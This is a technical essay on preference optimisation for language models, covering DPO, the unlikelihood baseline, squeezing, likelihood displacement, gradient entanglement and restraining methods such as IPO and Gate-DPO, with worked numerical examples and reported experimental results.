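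The type of response probably matters too. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to an excess push on "easy negatives", not to preference optimisation itself. Easy negatives are rejected responses on which the loss is already small, but DPO's weight often doesn't reduce the push on them enough.

None of these DPO models collapsed as the DPO paper's baseline did. After four epochs of ordinary DPO, Ren and Sutherland's Qwen model even beat its supervised starting point in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 64% of those judged by Claude. These figures exclude some degenerate responses, but only a few, since the number of comparisons stayed close to 1,000. A model can evidently undergo a fair amount of squeezing without collapsing. If squeezing explains the baseline's collapse, it must have gone much further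 there. That is plausible because the baseline's loss lacks DPO's weight, but none of these experiments tested it.

### One word over and over

If training flattened a collapsed model's probabilities, sampling would produce a jumble of unrelated words. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, the chance that the next one repeats the last is 1 in 50,000. Sampling would almost always choose the most likely token if training instead concentrated the probability on one token at each step, and the text could then repeat a single word.

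The samples in the DPO paper, which repeat "when" about a hundred times, clearly belong to the second kind, and flattening can't explain them. To produce them, a model must give a single token a probability of about 0.97 at each position. The four-token example passes that level at its seventh step. The direction of that change carries over to a real model, but the number of steps doesn't.

The garbled Wikipedia text in Jiang and colleagues' experiment with the 2019 loss looks more like flattening. It mixed unrelated words, and even at a lower learning rate the model's predictions became less certain towards the end of a text. The loss penalised repeated tokens chosen by greedy decoding, so each was the most probable token at its position when it was generated. A small step against the most probable token raises the probability of every other token, as the threshold T shows. The two kinds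 of nonsense may therefore come from penalising different tokens, although the losses and models also differed.

Squeezing doesn't seem to fully explain the "when" samples. If the most likely word at each position gained probability and nothing else changed, samples would come to resemble greedy decoding from the *starting* model. The baseline presumably started from a competent summariser, whose greedy summaries should be readable. In such a model, "when" would not be the most likely word after "girl when when".

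Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model with very peaked predictions is more likely to repeat phrases, which would connect squeezing to the older repetition problem. A language model tends to raise the probability of a word it has just repeated. Ordinary sampling usually breaks the resulting loops by drawing a different word, but a squeezed model gives other words little probability. Ren and Sutherland print two degenerate responses from their DPO models and say that such responses were less common when they reduced the squeezing, but they give no counts and present the connection as a possible explanation.

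That would explain why the model kept repeating "when", but not why it started. One possibility is that training often penalised the model's first choice. The dispreferred summaries were readable English, so where grammar nearly forces the next word, they usually contained the token the model ranked first. Lowering that token's probability benefits the second choice, which is often a poor fit at such positions. Another possibility is that updates from thousands of contexts, acting through shared parameters, added up to a general preference for one word. *Unlearners Can Lie* gives some support to this second explanation, because the tokens that took over there were often rare or irrelevant rather than ones the model had previously favoured. The free-logit derivation can't show which explanation is right, and it is also uncertain whether explanations based on a single training step hold over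 a whole run.

Rerunning the baseline on TL;DR could settle much of where the removed probability goes. At regular intervals during training, one would record the model's full next-token probabilities at each position, both on held-out human summaries and on the model's own output. One would first compute the entropy, the average of −log p over the model's predictions. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 10.8 when 50,000 tokens are equally likely. Rising entropy would indicate that the distribution is flattening, and falling entropy that it is concentrating on fewer tokens.

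The second is the rank that each newly most probable token had before preference training. If these tokens already ranked at or near the top, squeezing is the right diagnosis. If entropy falls but "when" becomes the most probable token in contexts where the starting model ranked it far down, then the probability did become concentrated, but something other than the one-step rule determined which token received it.

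The experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation come close to the first half of this test. They tracked preferred, dispreferred and most confident responses while training a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on TL;DR, and a modified optimiser kept the most confident responses from gaining probability. But those runs used DPO, so testing the explanation on the model that collapsed would take the same curves for the unweighted baseline and the earlier rank of each most confident response.

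## How the effect reaches good answers and text outside the data

Within a single next-token distribution, minimising likelihood moves probability towards tokens that are already likely. Preference training works on whole responses, and it can also move probability to responses outside the data, sometimes at the expense of the preferred ones. This can happen because a dataset contains only a few of the possible responses to each prompt, and the same parameters produce every response.

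### What a pair of responses leaves open

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, each a single token: a preferred summary, a dispreferred summary, and a third response that isn't in the dataset. The table compares a starting model, which is also DPO's reference model, with two possible results of training. In DPO's loss, β scales the comparison with the reference model.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unseen | Baseline loss, α = 1 | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | Likelihood plus 2019 loss |
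|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| Result A | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −6.80 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Result B | 0.00899 | 0.00001 | 0.991 | −6.80 | 0.41 | 4.71 |

Result A is what the developer wants. In result B, the model almost always writes the unseen response, which could be an excellent summary or a hundred repetitions of "when". The two results have the same loss under both DPO and the DPO paper's baseline at α = 1, because both losses depend only on the ratio of the listed responses' probabilities, which is 899 in each case.

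A smaller α helps only up to a point. At α = 0.5, the baseline's loss is −3.35 for result A and −1.04 for result B. But if the probability of the dispreferred response in result B falls further, to one in ten million, the loss is also −3.35. Under the 2019 loss, lowering the dispreferred response's probability can't make up for a fall in the preferred response's probability, because going from 0.001 to zero reduces the loss by only 0.001. When a likelihood term is added, the total loss is therefore far higher for result B than for result A.

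### Optimal models that rarely write a preferred response

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this for DPO. If a model minimises the loss, so does any model made from it by multiplying the probabilities of all listed responses to a prompt by the same factor below 1 and spreading the freed probability over unlisted responses in any way. Result B comes from result A this way, with a factor of 1/100.

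*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes which models are optimal for the DPO loss on a finite dataset, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that every response has its own parameter. The loss approaches its minimum whenever the probability of all dispreferred responses goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. A model can meet this condition while putting nearly all its probability on unseen text. Changing β affects how quickly training reaches such a model, but the model remains optimal at any positive β.

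The assumption about pairs is fairly realistic, since datasets often contain a single comparison per prompt. However, these theorems establish which outcomes the loss allows, and gradient descent need not reach them. With a separate logit for each of the three responses, the baseline's two pushes balance at α = 1, as they do at the first word where two summaries differ. One step at a learning rate of 1 changes the starting probabilities to 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, so the unseen response loses probability. The loss allows result B because information is missing, but something else has to push the model towards that result.

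*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) shows such a push in a small experiment. A three-layer network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The eight responses in the data each started with a probability of 0.12. Over 500 epochs of DPO, the preferred responses became more likely and then less likely, while the unseen ones gained probability. The effect was mild when the preferred and rejected responses both started out likely. Yan and colleagues warn that the toy network exaggerates what happens in real language models.

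They explain the reversal by the slope of the loss. As the rejected response becomes unlikely, the slope with respect to its probability grows far larger than the slope with respect to the preferred response's probability, so training eventually only suppresses the rejected response. They then argue, without a proof, that the preferred response also becomes less likely because it resembles the rejected one, and that the freed probability spreads at random over unseen responses.

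The argument about slopes is weak because the two slopes with respect to *log*-probabilities always have the same size, and training uses these slopes to update the network's weights. The resemblance between responses matters more. If every response to every prompt had its own logit, each update would raise only the preferred response's logit, so that response could never become less likely. The fall in its probability must therefore come from weights that the responses share.

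*Rethinking DPO* also reports measured shifts of probability to responses outside the dataset. These shifts aren't necessarily harmful, because those responses include every good summary that isn't in the dataset.

### Gradient entanglement

How does an update against one response change another? Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the answer from the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Let g(w) be the gradient for the preferred response and g(l) the gradient for the dispreferred one. Applied to the DPO paper's baseline, their general formula gives, for a small step,

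change in log p(preferred) ≈ η × (|g(w)|² − α g(w)·g(l)),

change in log p(dispreferred) ≈ η × (g(w)·g(l) − α |g(l)|²).

The inner product g(w)·g(l) multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It is large and positive when raising the likelihood of one response would also raise the likelihood of the other. For DPO, α is 1 and the shrinking weight multiplies η.

Suppose the preferred response's gradient has length 3, the dispreferred response's has length 5, and their inner product is 12. At α = 1, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by (9 − 12)η = −3η and that of the dispreferred one by (12 − 25)η = −13η. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between them grows by 10η, so the loss falls. At α = 0.5, the preferred response's log-probability rises by 3η and the dispreferred one's falls by 0.5η. If the preferred response had the longer gradient,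 both could become more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement, and they often found that the dispreferred gradient was longer.

They trained the language model Mistral 7B on TL;DR, the dataset on which the baseline collapsed. Under DPO, both preferred and dispreferred summaries tended to become less likely. These curves plot only probabilities, so they don't show whether the model's own summaries got worse.

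Identical words in the two responses can cause the coupling. Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.8 after "positive", in the preferred response, and 0.6 after "negative", in the dispreferred one. The upward push on its logit is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the downward push is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the two contexts had separate logits, neither push would affect the other context. But if shared parameters apply both pushes at full strength in both contexts, the net push on "sentiment" is −0.2 in each, and the word becomes less likely in the preferred response too. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for responses that differ in one word. A small training step leaves the probabilities of the words before the difference unchanged, raises the probability of the preferred word, and lowers the probabilities of the words after it in the preferred response. The proof assumes that these later words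 are at least as likely in the preferred response as in the dispreferred one, which is true of "sentiment" here.

In a test of this idea with GPT-2 small on the sentiment of tweets, DPO made the preferred response more likely when the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative." When both ended in the same extra word, "sentiment", the preferred response became less likely, and a longer shared ending ("sentiment based on my judgement") reduced its likelihood further. The gradients for the identical words were strongly aligned, while those for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions.

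However, the formula did not predict these falls. Given the measured gradients, it predicted that the preferred response would still become more likely with either ending. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an approximation for small steps may be too crude here. The experiment therefore supports the link between shared words and falling probabilities better than it supports the exact condition.

### Displacement between single words

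In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They showed that the effect occurs even with short responses and small datasets. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the lowest probability that the preferred token reached, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

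| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and forms of "no" |
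| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and forms of "sure" |

The largest fall in probability, with Llama-3-8B, was harmless because the model still output yes, spelled differently. In the smaller fall, from 0.65 to 0.44 with Gemma-2B, some of the probability moved to the opposite answer. The size of a fall therefore doesn't show how harmful it is.

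To explain where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues look at how the network computes its logits. From the text so far, it produces a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Preference training moves the hidden embedding in the direction

unembedding of the preferred token − unembedding of the dispreferred token.

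Every token whose unembedding points that way gains, whether or not it appears in the data.

Suppose each list has a single entry, which measures how negative a word is: −2 for "Yes", 2 for "No" and 3 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction 2 − 3 = −1, away from negative words. A step of size 1 changes the logit of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both. Training also changes the unembeddings in a way that favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

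By contrast, Yuan and colleagues had proved that the preferred token always gains probability when responses are one token long. Their proof assumes that the hidden embeddings are frozen, which removes the effect in this example, and that all plausible tokens start out equally likely. The experiments still partly disagree. "Positive" gained probability in GPT-2 small when trained against "Negative", whereas "Yes" lost probability in all three other models when trained against "No". The experiments also used different prompts and numbers of examples, so the cause of the disagreement isn't clear.

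### The CHES score

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Razin and colleagues analyse this by treating the embeddings as if training could change each one directly, and from the result they derive a measure of similarity between responses. Let H(w) be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and H(l) the sum along the dispreferred one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

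CHES = H(w)·H(l) − |H(w)|².

The condition for gradient entanglement has the same form but uses gradients instead of embeddings. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood.

They tested the score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each of three models, they ranked all pairs by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points from the lowest to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the likelihood of preferred responses fell. Preferred responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups and more likely in the lowest-scoring ones.

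Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the falls. This limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the experiment with shared endings, where the two responses were nearly identical. In ordinary preference data, similarity in the model's internal representation seems to matter more than similarity in wording.

A longer dispreferred response also tends to raise the score, because it adds more inner products between the hidden embeddings of the two responses, and more than 99% of these were positive in Llama-3-8B. In pairs with high scores, the dispreferred response was often the longer one, which fits the earlier derivation that long responses receive more downward pushes.

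### Spillover to other answers and lost refusals

Training on a pair also changes the likelihood of some responses outside it. When Kim and colleagues took a single gradient step on one pair, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. When they took one step on a whole dataset instead, many preferred responses became less likely.

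They conclude that similarity in meaning is partly responsible for likelihood displacement. The single-pair test shows that an update on one pair also affects other text, and many such effects could plausibly add up to a fall in likelihood. But the test doesn't establish how much of the fall on the full dataset came from similar meanings rather than shared words or length.

Razin and colleagues found a case where displacement did obvious harm. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both or neither response was a refusal, a reward model picked the better one.

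On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after DPO, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts dropped similarly. The training did not reward helpfulness, so these drops were not a trade-off between safety and another goal that the loss encouraged.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Such a pair is like "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers that of similar refusals, and the probability can move to answers that comply. Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, but so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers, so the refusal pairs were not the only cause. When the pairs came from a separate set of responses with human labels, preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop. The similarity of the responses therefore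 seems to matter more than the mere use of negative examples.

### Fluent errors and repeated words

Likelihood displacement, in which training moves probability away from preferred responses, doesn't by itself explain gibberish. A model affected by it may answer "Yes" instead of "No", or comply with a request it was trained to refuse, but it still writes normal English. The DPO paper's unlikelihood baseline also moved probability away from preferred responses, but its output repeated the word "when".

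A model needs badly damaged predictions at nearly every position to write "when" a hundred times, but a much smaller change can produce a fluent failure. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 74.4% of the time, and its refusals begin with words that compliant answers don't use. Cutting the rate to 33.4% lowers the log-probability of a refusal by only 0.8, and the whole change can occur in the opening words. After a different opening, the model's ordinary predictions produce a fluent answer. For a 60-token refusal, a fall of 0.8 raises perplexity by just over 1%, which someone monitoring it could easily miss.

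Fisch and colleagues describe one way preference training could produce such damage. They analyse a bag-of-words model, which gives each word one logit and uses it at every position. For example, the preferred text "when he called when she left" has two more occurrences of "when" than the dispreferred text "he called and she left early", and one fewer each of "and" and "early". Because the texts are equally long, DPO and the baseline at α = 1 both change the logits in proportion to these differences. The table shows the words' log-probabilities as the total push grows, starting with all seven words equally likely.

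| Total push | Preferred text | Dispreferred text | "When" six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.7 | −11.7 | −11.7 |
| 1 | −11.0 | −17.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | −16.5 | −28.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −24.1 | −42.1 | −0.06 |

The gap between the preferred and dispreferred text grows at every step, so the loss keeps falling. But the preferred text gains probability only briefly, and by the last row the model writes nothing but "when" 94% of the time. Fisch and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, probability moves from the preferred text to strings made only of the words with the largest surplus in that text.

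A real language model uses context, so this example can't show that the baseline collapsed for the same reason. It does illustrate the earlier conjecture that updates from many contexts add up to a general preference for one word. An easy first check would be to count "when" in the preferred and dispreferred TL;DR summaries. If the word isn't more common in the preferred ones, this explanation becomes much less plausible.

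We don't yet know why training produces fluent errors in some cases and gibberish in others. Razin and colleagues say that it is generally hard to describe which responses will gain probability, and they chose refusals partly because the results are easy to classify. The outcome plausibly depends on how far training goes. DPO's push, unlike the baseline's, fades as the gap between the responses widens, which may stop training after the model has changed its answers but before it stops writing grammatically. If so, the baseline would produce fluent errors before gibberish. One could check this by training it on the refusal pairs and reading its answers at regular intervals.

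How the responses in each pair differ may also matter. If most pairs differ in the same way, such as one refusing and the other complying, training could shift the model in that direction on other fluent answers too, because they share parameters. Pairs of competent summaries may have no consistent difference in meaning, so the most consistent signal left might be that some words appear slightly more often on one side. This is a guess, but it fits the contrast between the refusals and the TL;DR summaries.

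## What restrains likelihood minimisation in preference training

DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, as the failed baseline did, yet it produces good summaries. "Unconstrained" must therefore refer to some other difference between the two methods.

### DPO's loss and its weight

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a reward r, the best possible model under that objective is

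p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(p(y) / p_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The derivation then uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a rater prefers one response to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Both responses to a prompt have the same Z, so it cancels. What remains is the preferred response's lead over the dispreferred one, relative to the reference model:

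M = [log p(preferred) − log p_ref(preferred)] − [log p(dispreferred) − log p_ref(dispreferred)].

The DPO loss is −log σ(βM), and its gradient is

−β × σ(−βM) × [gradient of log p(preferred) − gradient of log p(dispreferred)].

The part in square brackets is the baseline's update at α = 1. Wang and colleagues show the similarity by writing DPO as the difference of the two log-probabilities times a weight held constant within each training step. That weight is always 1 in the baseline, whereas in DPO it is σ(−βM), apart from the fixed factor β, and shrinks as the lead grows.

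The table gives the weight for β = 0.1, the DPO paper's default, and for β = 0.5, its setting for TL;DR summaries. The step counts are for a hypothetical case where one update at the starting weight increases the lead by 1.

| Lead M | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Steps at constant weight | Steps, β = 0.1 | Steps, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 10 | 14 | 150 |
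| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00005 | 20 | 42 | 22,000 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 10⁻¹¹ | 50 | 760 | 72 billion |

On summaries, DPO's push should have nearly vanished by the time the lead reached 20, while nothing in the baseline's loss would have weakened the baseline's push.

These step counts assume plain gradient descent. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which partly compensates when the gradient shrinks across all pairs, as AdamW does for NPO.

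*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* finds this weight too weak against easy negatives, specifically where σ(βM) is between about 0.8 and 0.99. At β = 0.1, this range corresponds to leads between about 14 and 46. A more basic limitation is that the weight depends only on the lead. At the start of training, every pair has a lead of zero and a weight of 0.5, whether the dispreferred response has a log-probability of −40 or −400. The squeezing effect is worst when the penalised text is already improbable, but the weight doesn't account for this.

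### Fading weight, reference model and KL penalty

"Constraint" can mean a weight that shrinks during training, a comparison with the reference model, or a KL penalty on what the model generates. The unlikelihood baseline has none of these, so we can't tell from its collapse which one would have prevented it.

A weight that shrinks as unwanted text becomes less likely weakens the push to lower its probability further, and it doesn't require a reference model. The 2019 unlikelihood loss has such a weight, p/(1 − p), where p is the current probability of the unwanted token.

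A comparison with the reference model has no effect on its own. Replacing log p with log p − log p_ref in both terms of the baseline's loss would leave training unchanged, because the reference model is frozen and the added terms are constants with zero gradient. In DPO the reference model matters only because the weight on each pair depends on how much the preferred response's lead has changed from its lead under the reference model. Suppose a preferred summary starts with a log-probability of −110 and a dispreferred one with −80. With the reference model, the weight starts at 0.5. Without it, the preferred summary would start 30 behind, and the weight at β = 0.1 would be 0.95. If the two log-probabilities were swapped, the weight without the reference model would be 0.05 and the pair would hardly affect training.

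A KL penalty applies to whatever the current model writes, including text that appears in no preference pair. In the three-response example from the previous section, DPO's loss was the same whether the probability moved to the preferred response or to the unseen one. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.62 in the first case and 2.24 in the second, so a KL penalty would favour the preferred response. The penalty can still fail when the reward is large enough, as it did in the summarisation runs of Huang and colleagues.

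DPO's derivation begins with a KL penalty, but its loss on a dataset of pairs doesn't include one. If the data gave the correct difference in log-probability between every two possible responses to a prompt, those differences and the rule that probabilities add up to one would determine the whole distribution, which would be the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. But one pair of summaries gives only one difference and no information about the other responses. Some later methods add an explicit restraint like the KL penalty. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* cites one from 2025 that uses KL divergence to limit how far the model drifts.

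### DPO has no finite minimum either

DPO's loss depends only on M, so it permits likelihood displacement, as the three-response example showed. The loss equals log(1 + exp(−βM)), which falls towards zero as M grows but never reaches it, so a model that can fit a finite set of consistently labelled pairs can always lower the loss further by increasing the leads.

Disagreement between raters would keep the best lead finite. If 65 out of 100 raters preferred the first of two summaries and the dataset recorded all their votes, the best lead would be log(65/35)/β, or about 6.2 at β = 0.1. Beyond that, the 35 contrary votes would push the lead down more strongly than the other 65 pushed it up. But a typical dataset contains only one vote per pair, which DPO treats as unanimous, so the best lead is infinite.

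Azar and colleagues raised this objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises it, DPO overfits and ignores the KL term when preferences are nearly deterministic. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports their further point that the older approach's separate reward model was an important source of regularisation, which DPO loses.

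The baseline and DPO at the same β and α = 1 therefore differ in speed. In the idealised setting of the table, a thousand steps give the baseline a lead of 1,000 and DPO, at β = 0.1, a lead of about 53. Developers who stop DPO after a few epochs do so while the leads are still modest. Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether a slight drop in DPO's win rate late in training on dialogue was a sign of over-optimisation.

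### Likelihood terms on the preferred response

The most direct way to stop the likelihood of the preferred response from falling is to train on that response by maximum likelihood as well. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) adds such a term, divided by the length of the response, to the DPO loss. In each round, the current model writes several chains of reasoning with answers, and the next model is trained on pairs of better and worse ones, chosen using a reward. The previous round's model then becomes the reference, which sets every lead back to zero and DPO's weight back to 0.5. Comparison with a reference that changes every round can't limit the total drift over many rounds, so the likelihood term matters more here than in a single run of DPO.

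The baseline also had a likelihood term, but this didn't prevent the baseline's collapse, because a further fall in the dispreferred response's log-probability can offset any fall in the preferred one's. A likelihood term can help DPO because DPO's loss starts at 0.69 and can't go below zero, so lowering it can offset a rise of at most 0.69 in the rest of the loss. If the likelihood term has a weight of 1, any model with a lower total loss than the starting model has preferred responses whose average log-probability per token has fallen by at most 0.69. For a 60-token summary, that still allows a total fall of about 42, because the likelihood term is divided by length. Without the division, the limit would be 0.69 for the whole response.

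*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model. The penalty subtracts λ times the fall in that response's log-likelihood from its lead over the dispreferred response. Suppose λ = 5 and the log-likelihood has fallen by 10 for the preferred response and 30 for the dispreferred one. The penalty changes the lead from 20 to −30, which raises the gradient weight at β = 0.1 from 0.12 to 0.95. It also makes the upward push on the preferred response six times as large as the downward push on the dispreferred one.

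Mouiche and Bahi describe DPO-Positive as preventing the preferred response's likelihood from decreasing. The formula is a little weaker, since it penalises a decrease without ruling it out. The penalty sits inside the same one-sided function of the lead, so a large enough fall in the dispreferred response's likelihood can still offset it. In the example, the loss would again count a lead of 20 if the dispreferred response lost 80.

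### A target for the lead

Azar and colleagues' own remedy was identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the lead a target:

loss = (M − 1/(2τ))².

With τ = 0.1, IPO's target lead is 5, and training moves the lead towards 5 from either side. Unlike DPO, IPO has a finite best lead even when every label is consistent.

IPO's derivation starts from a KL-penalised objective that replaces the reward with the probability that raters prefer a response, which lies between 0 and 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) says this is why IPO resists over-optimisation, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term. The optimal model under IPO's objective multiplies each response's reference probability by at most exp(1/τ) before rescaling. With τ = 0.1, gibberish with a log-probability of −100 under the reference model could rise to −90 at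 most, so the optimal model would still almost never write it.

The dataset version of IPO loses this guarantee. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) links the squared loss to a single, well-defined best model, but its proof assumes that every response has a positive chance of appearing in a comparison. A dataset with one pair per prompt leaves out nearly every response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* concludes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities close to its value under the reference model, but not the probabilities themselves. Both can still fall together by any amount.

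A fixed target also has a drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can have zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model puts the preferred response's log-likelihood too far below the rejected one's. At τ = 0.1, zero loss means the gap has shifted by 5 nats in the preferred response's favour, so a preferred response that starts 12 nats behind ends 7 behind.

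Early evidence for IPO came from a small synthetic problem with a few fixed options. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DPO was prone to overfitting on this problem and IPO could avoid it. Mouiche and Bahi have since compared the two on a language model, along with several newer methods.

### Weights that depend on absolute probability

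In several methods from 2025 and 2026, how strongly training lowers the likelihood of a dispreferred response depends on how unlikely that response already is. This restores a property of the 2019 unlikelihood loss.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the dispreferred response's part of the lead by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The 60-token summary with a log-probability of −80 has an s of 0.26 and a gate of nearly 1, so training treats it as DPO would. At s = 0.10, which for 60 tokens means a log-probability of −138, the gate is 0.5. At s = 0.05 it is 0.08, and it never goes below 0.007. The gate has a second effect, because a smaller contribution from the dispreferred response makes the lead grow more slowly. DPO's weight then fades later, and the preferred response goes on receiving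 an upward push.

The table shows changes in log-probability after training a Pythia model with 410 million parameters on 5,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the model's implicit rewards towards fixed targets, and DPO-Shift reduces the dispreferred term by the same factor for every pair.

| Method | Lead | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
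| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, rare-token version | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

IPO removes most of the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses, as expected when the lead is bounded. The comparison between IPO and Gate-DPO is more informative because both ended with a lead of 8.48. Unrelated responses lost 7.82 under IPO and only 1.42 under Gate-DPO, so the gate did something beyond limiting the lead. The comparison with DPO is harder to interpret because DPO's lead was much larger. It would help to know how far preferred and unrelated responses had fallen when DPO's lead passed 8.5.

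The rare-token version bases its gate on the response's least likely tokens, and with its settings the gate never falls below 0.44. It still reversed the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses, so removing about half the downward push may be enough to do that. This is consistent with the entanglement formulas of Yuan and colleagues, in which halving α can turn a fall in the preferred response's likelihood into a rise. DPO-Shift's poor result seems to count against a uniform reduction, but that depends on how large its factor was. A run with a constant factor of one half would be a useful control.

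Preferred responses became more likely with Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that the answers improved is much weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged pairs of answers to 30 held-out prompts, and the gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in each of 32 comparisons. With so few prompts, most of these results would not be statistically significant individually, and they aren't independent because the comparisons share prompts and models.

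*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) had already proposed a similar weight for models that take images as well as text. It depends on the dispreferred response's average log-probability per token and falls all the way to zero as the response becomes less likely. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human image captions, compared with 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for supervised fine-tuning alone. On MMMU, a test that combines several task types, the scores were 74.6, 71.1 and 71.8 respectively. The method also changes the supervised stage before preference training, so these comparisons test both changes at once, although in the paper's ablations most of the gain came from the weight.

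*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the 2019 loss as one of three alternative penalties added to DPO. The penalty applies to the response that the *reference* model writes under greedy decoding, and only while the current model gives the dispreferred response a higher probability than the preferred one. (The method shares the abbreviation DPOP with DPO-Positive, but the two have little else in common.) Because the greedy response starts out likely, the 2019 loss lowers its probability strongly at first, then more weakly as that probability falls. By the one-step rule for softmax, lowering it should also counteract squeezing.

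### Changing the optimiser

In the experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation, the DPO loss stays the same but the weights are updated differently. Before each update, the method shifts the weights of the network's output layer a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. In the analysis behind the method, which uses the same kind of simplified classifier as Ren and Sutherland's, negative updates grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and a shift with the right sign slows this growth. Training takes only 2–3% longer.

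With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-5-mini as the judge, this raised DPO's win rate against the supervised model from 84.2% to 89.6% on TL;DR and from 70.5% to 72.3% on Helpful and Harmless. The win rate against human-preferred responses rose from 34.8% to 36.6% on TL;DR and from 56.4% to 60.5% on Helpful and Harmless. Of the four values of ρ tested, only 0.0001 improved all four win rates. The other three lowered the win rate against preferred summaries on TL;DR.

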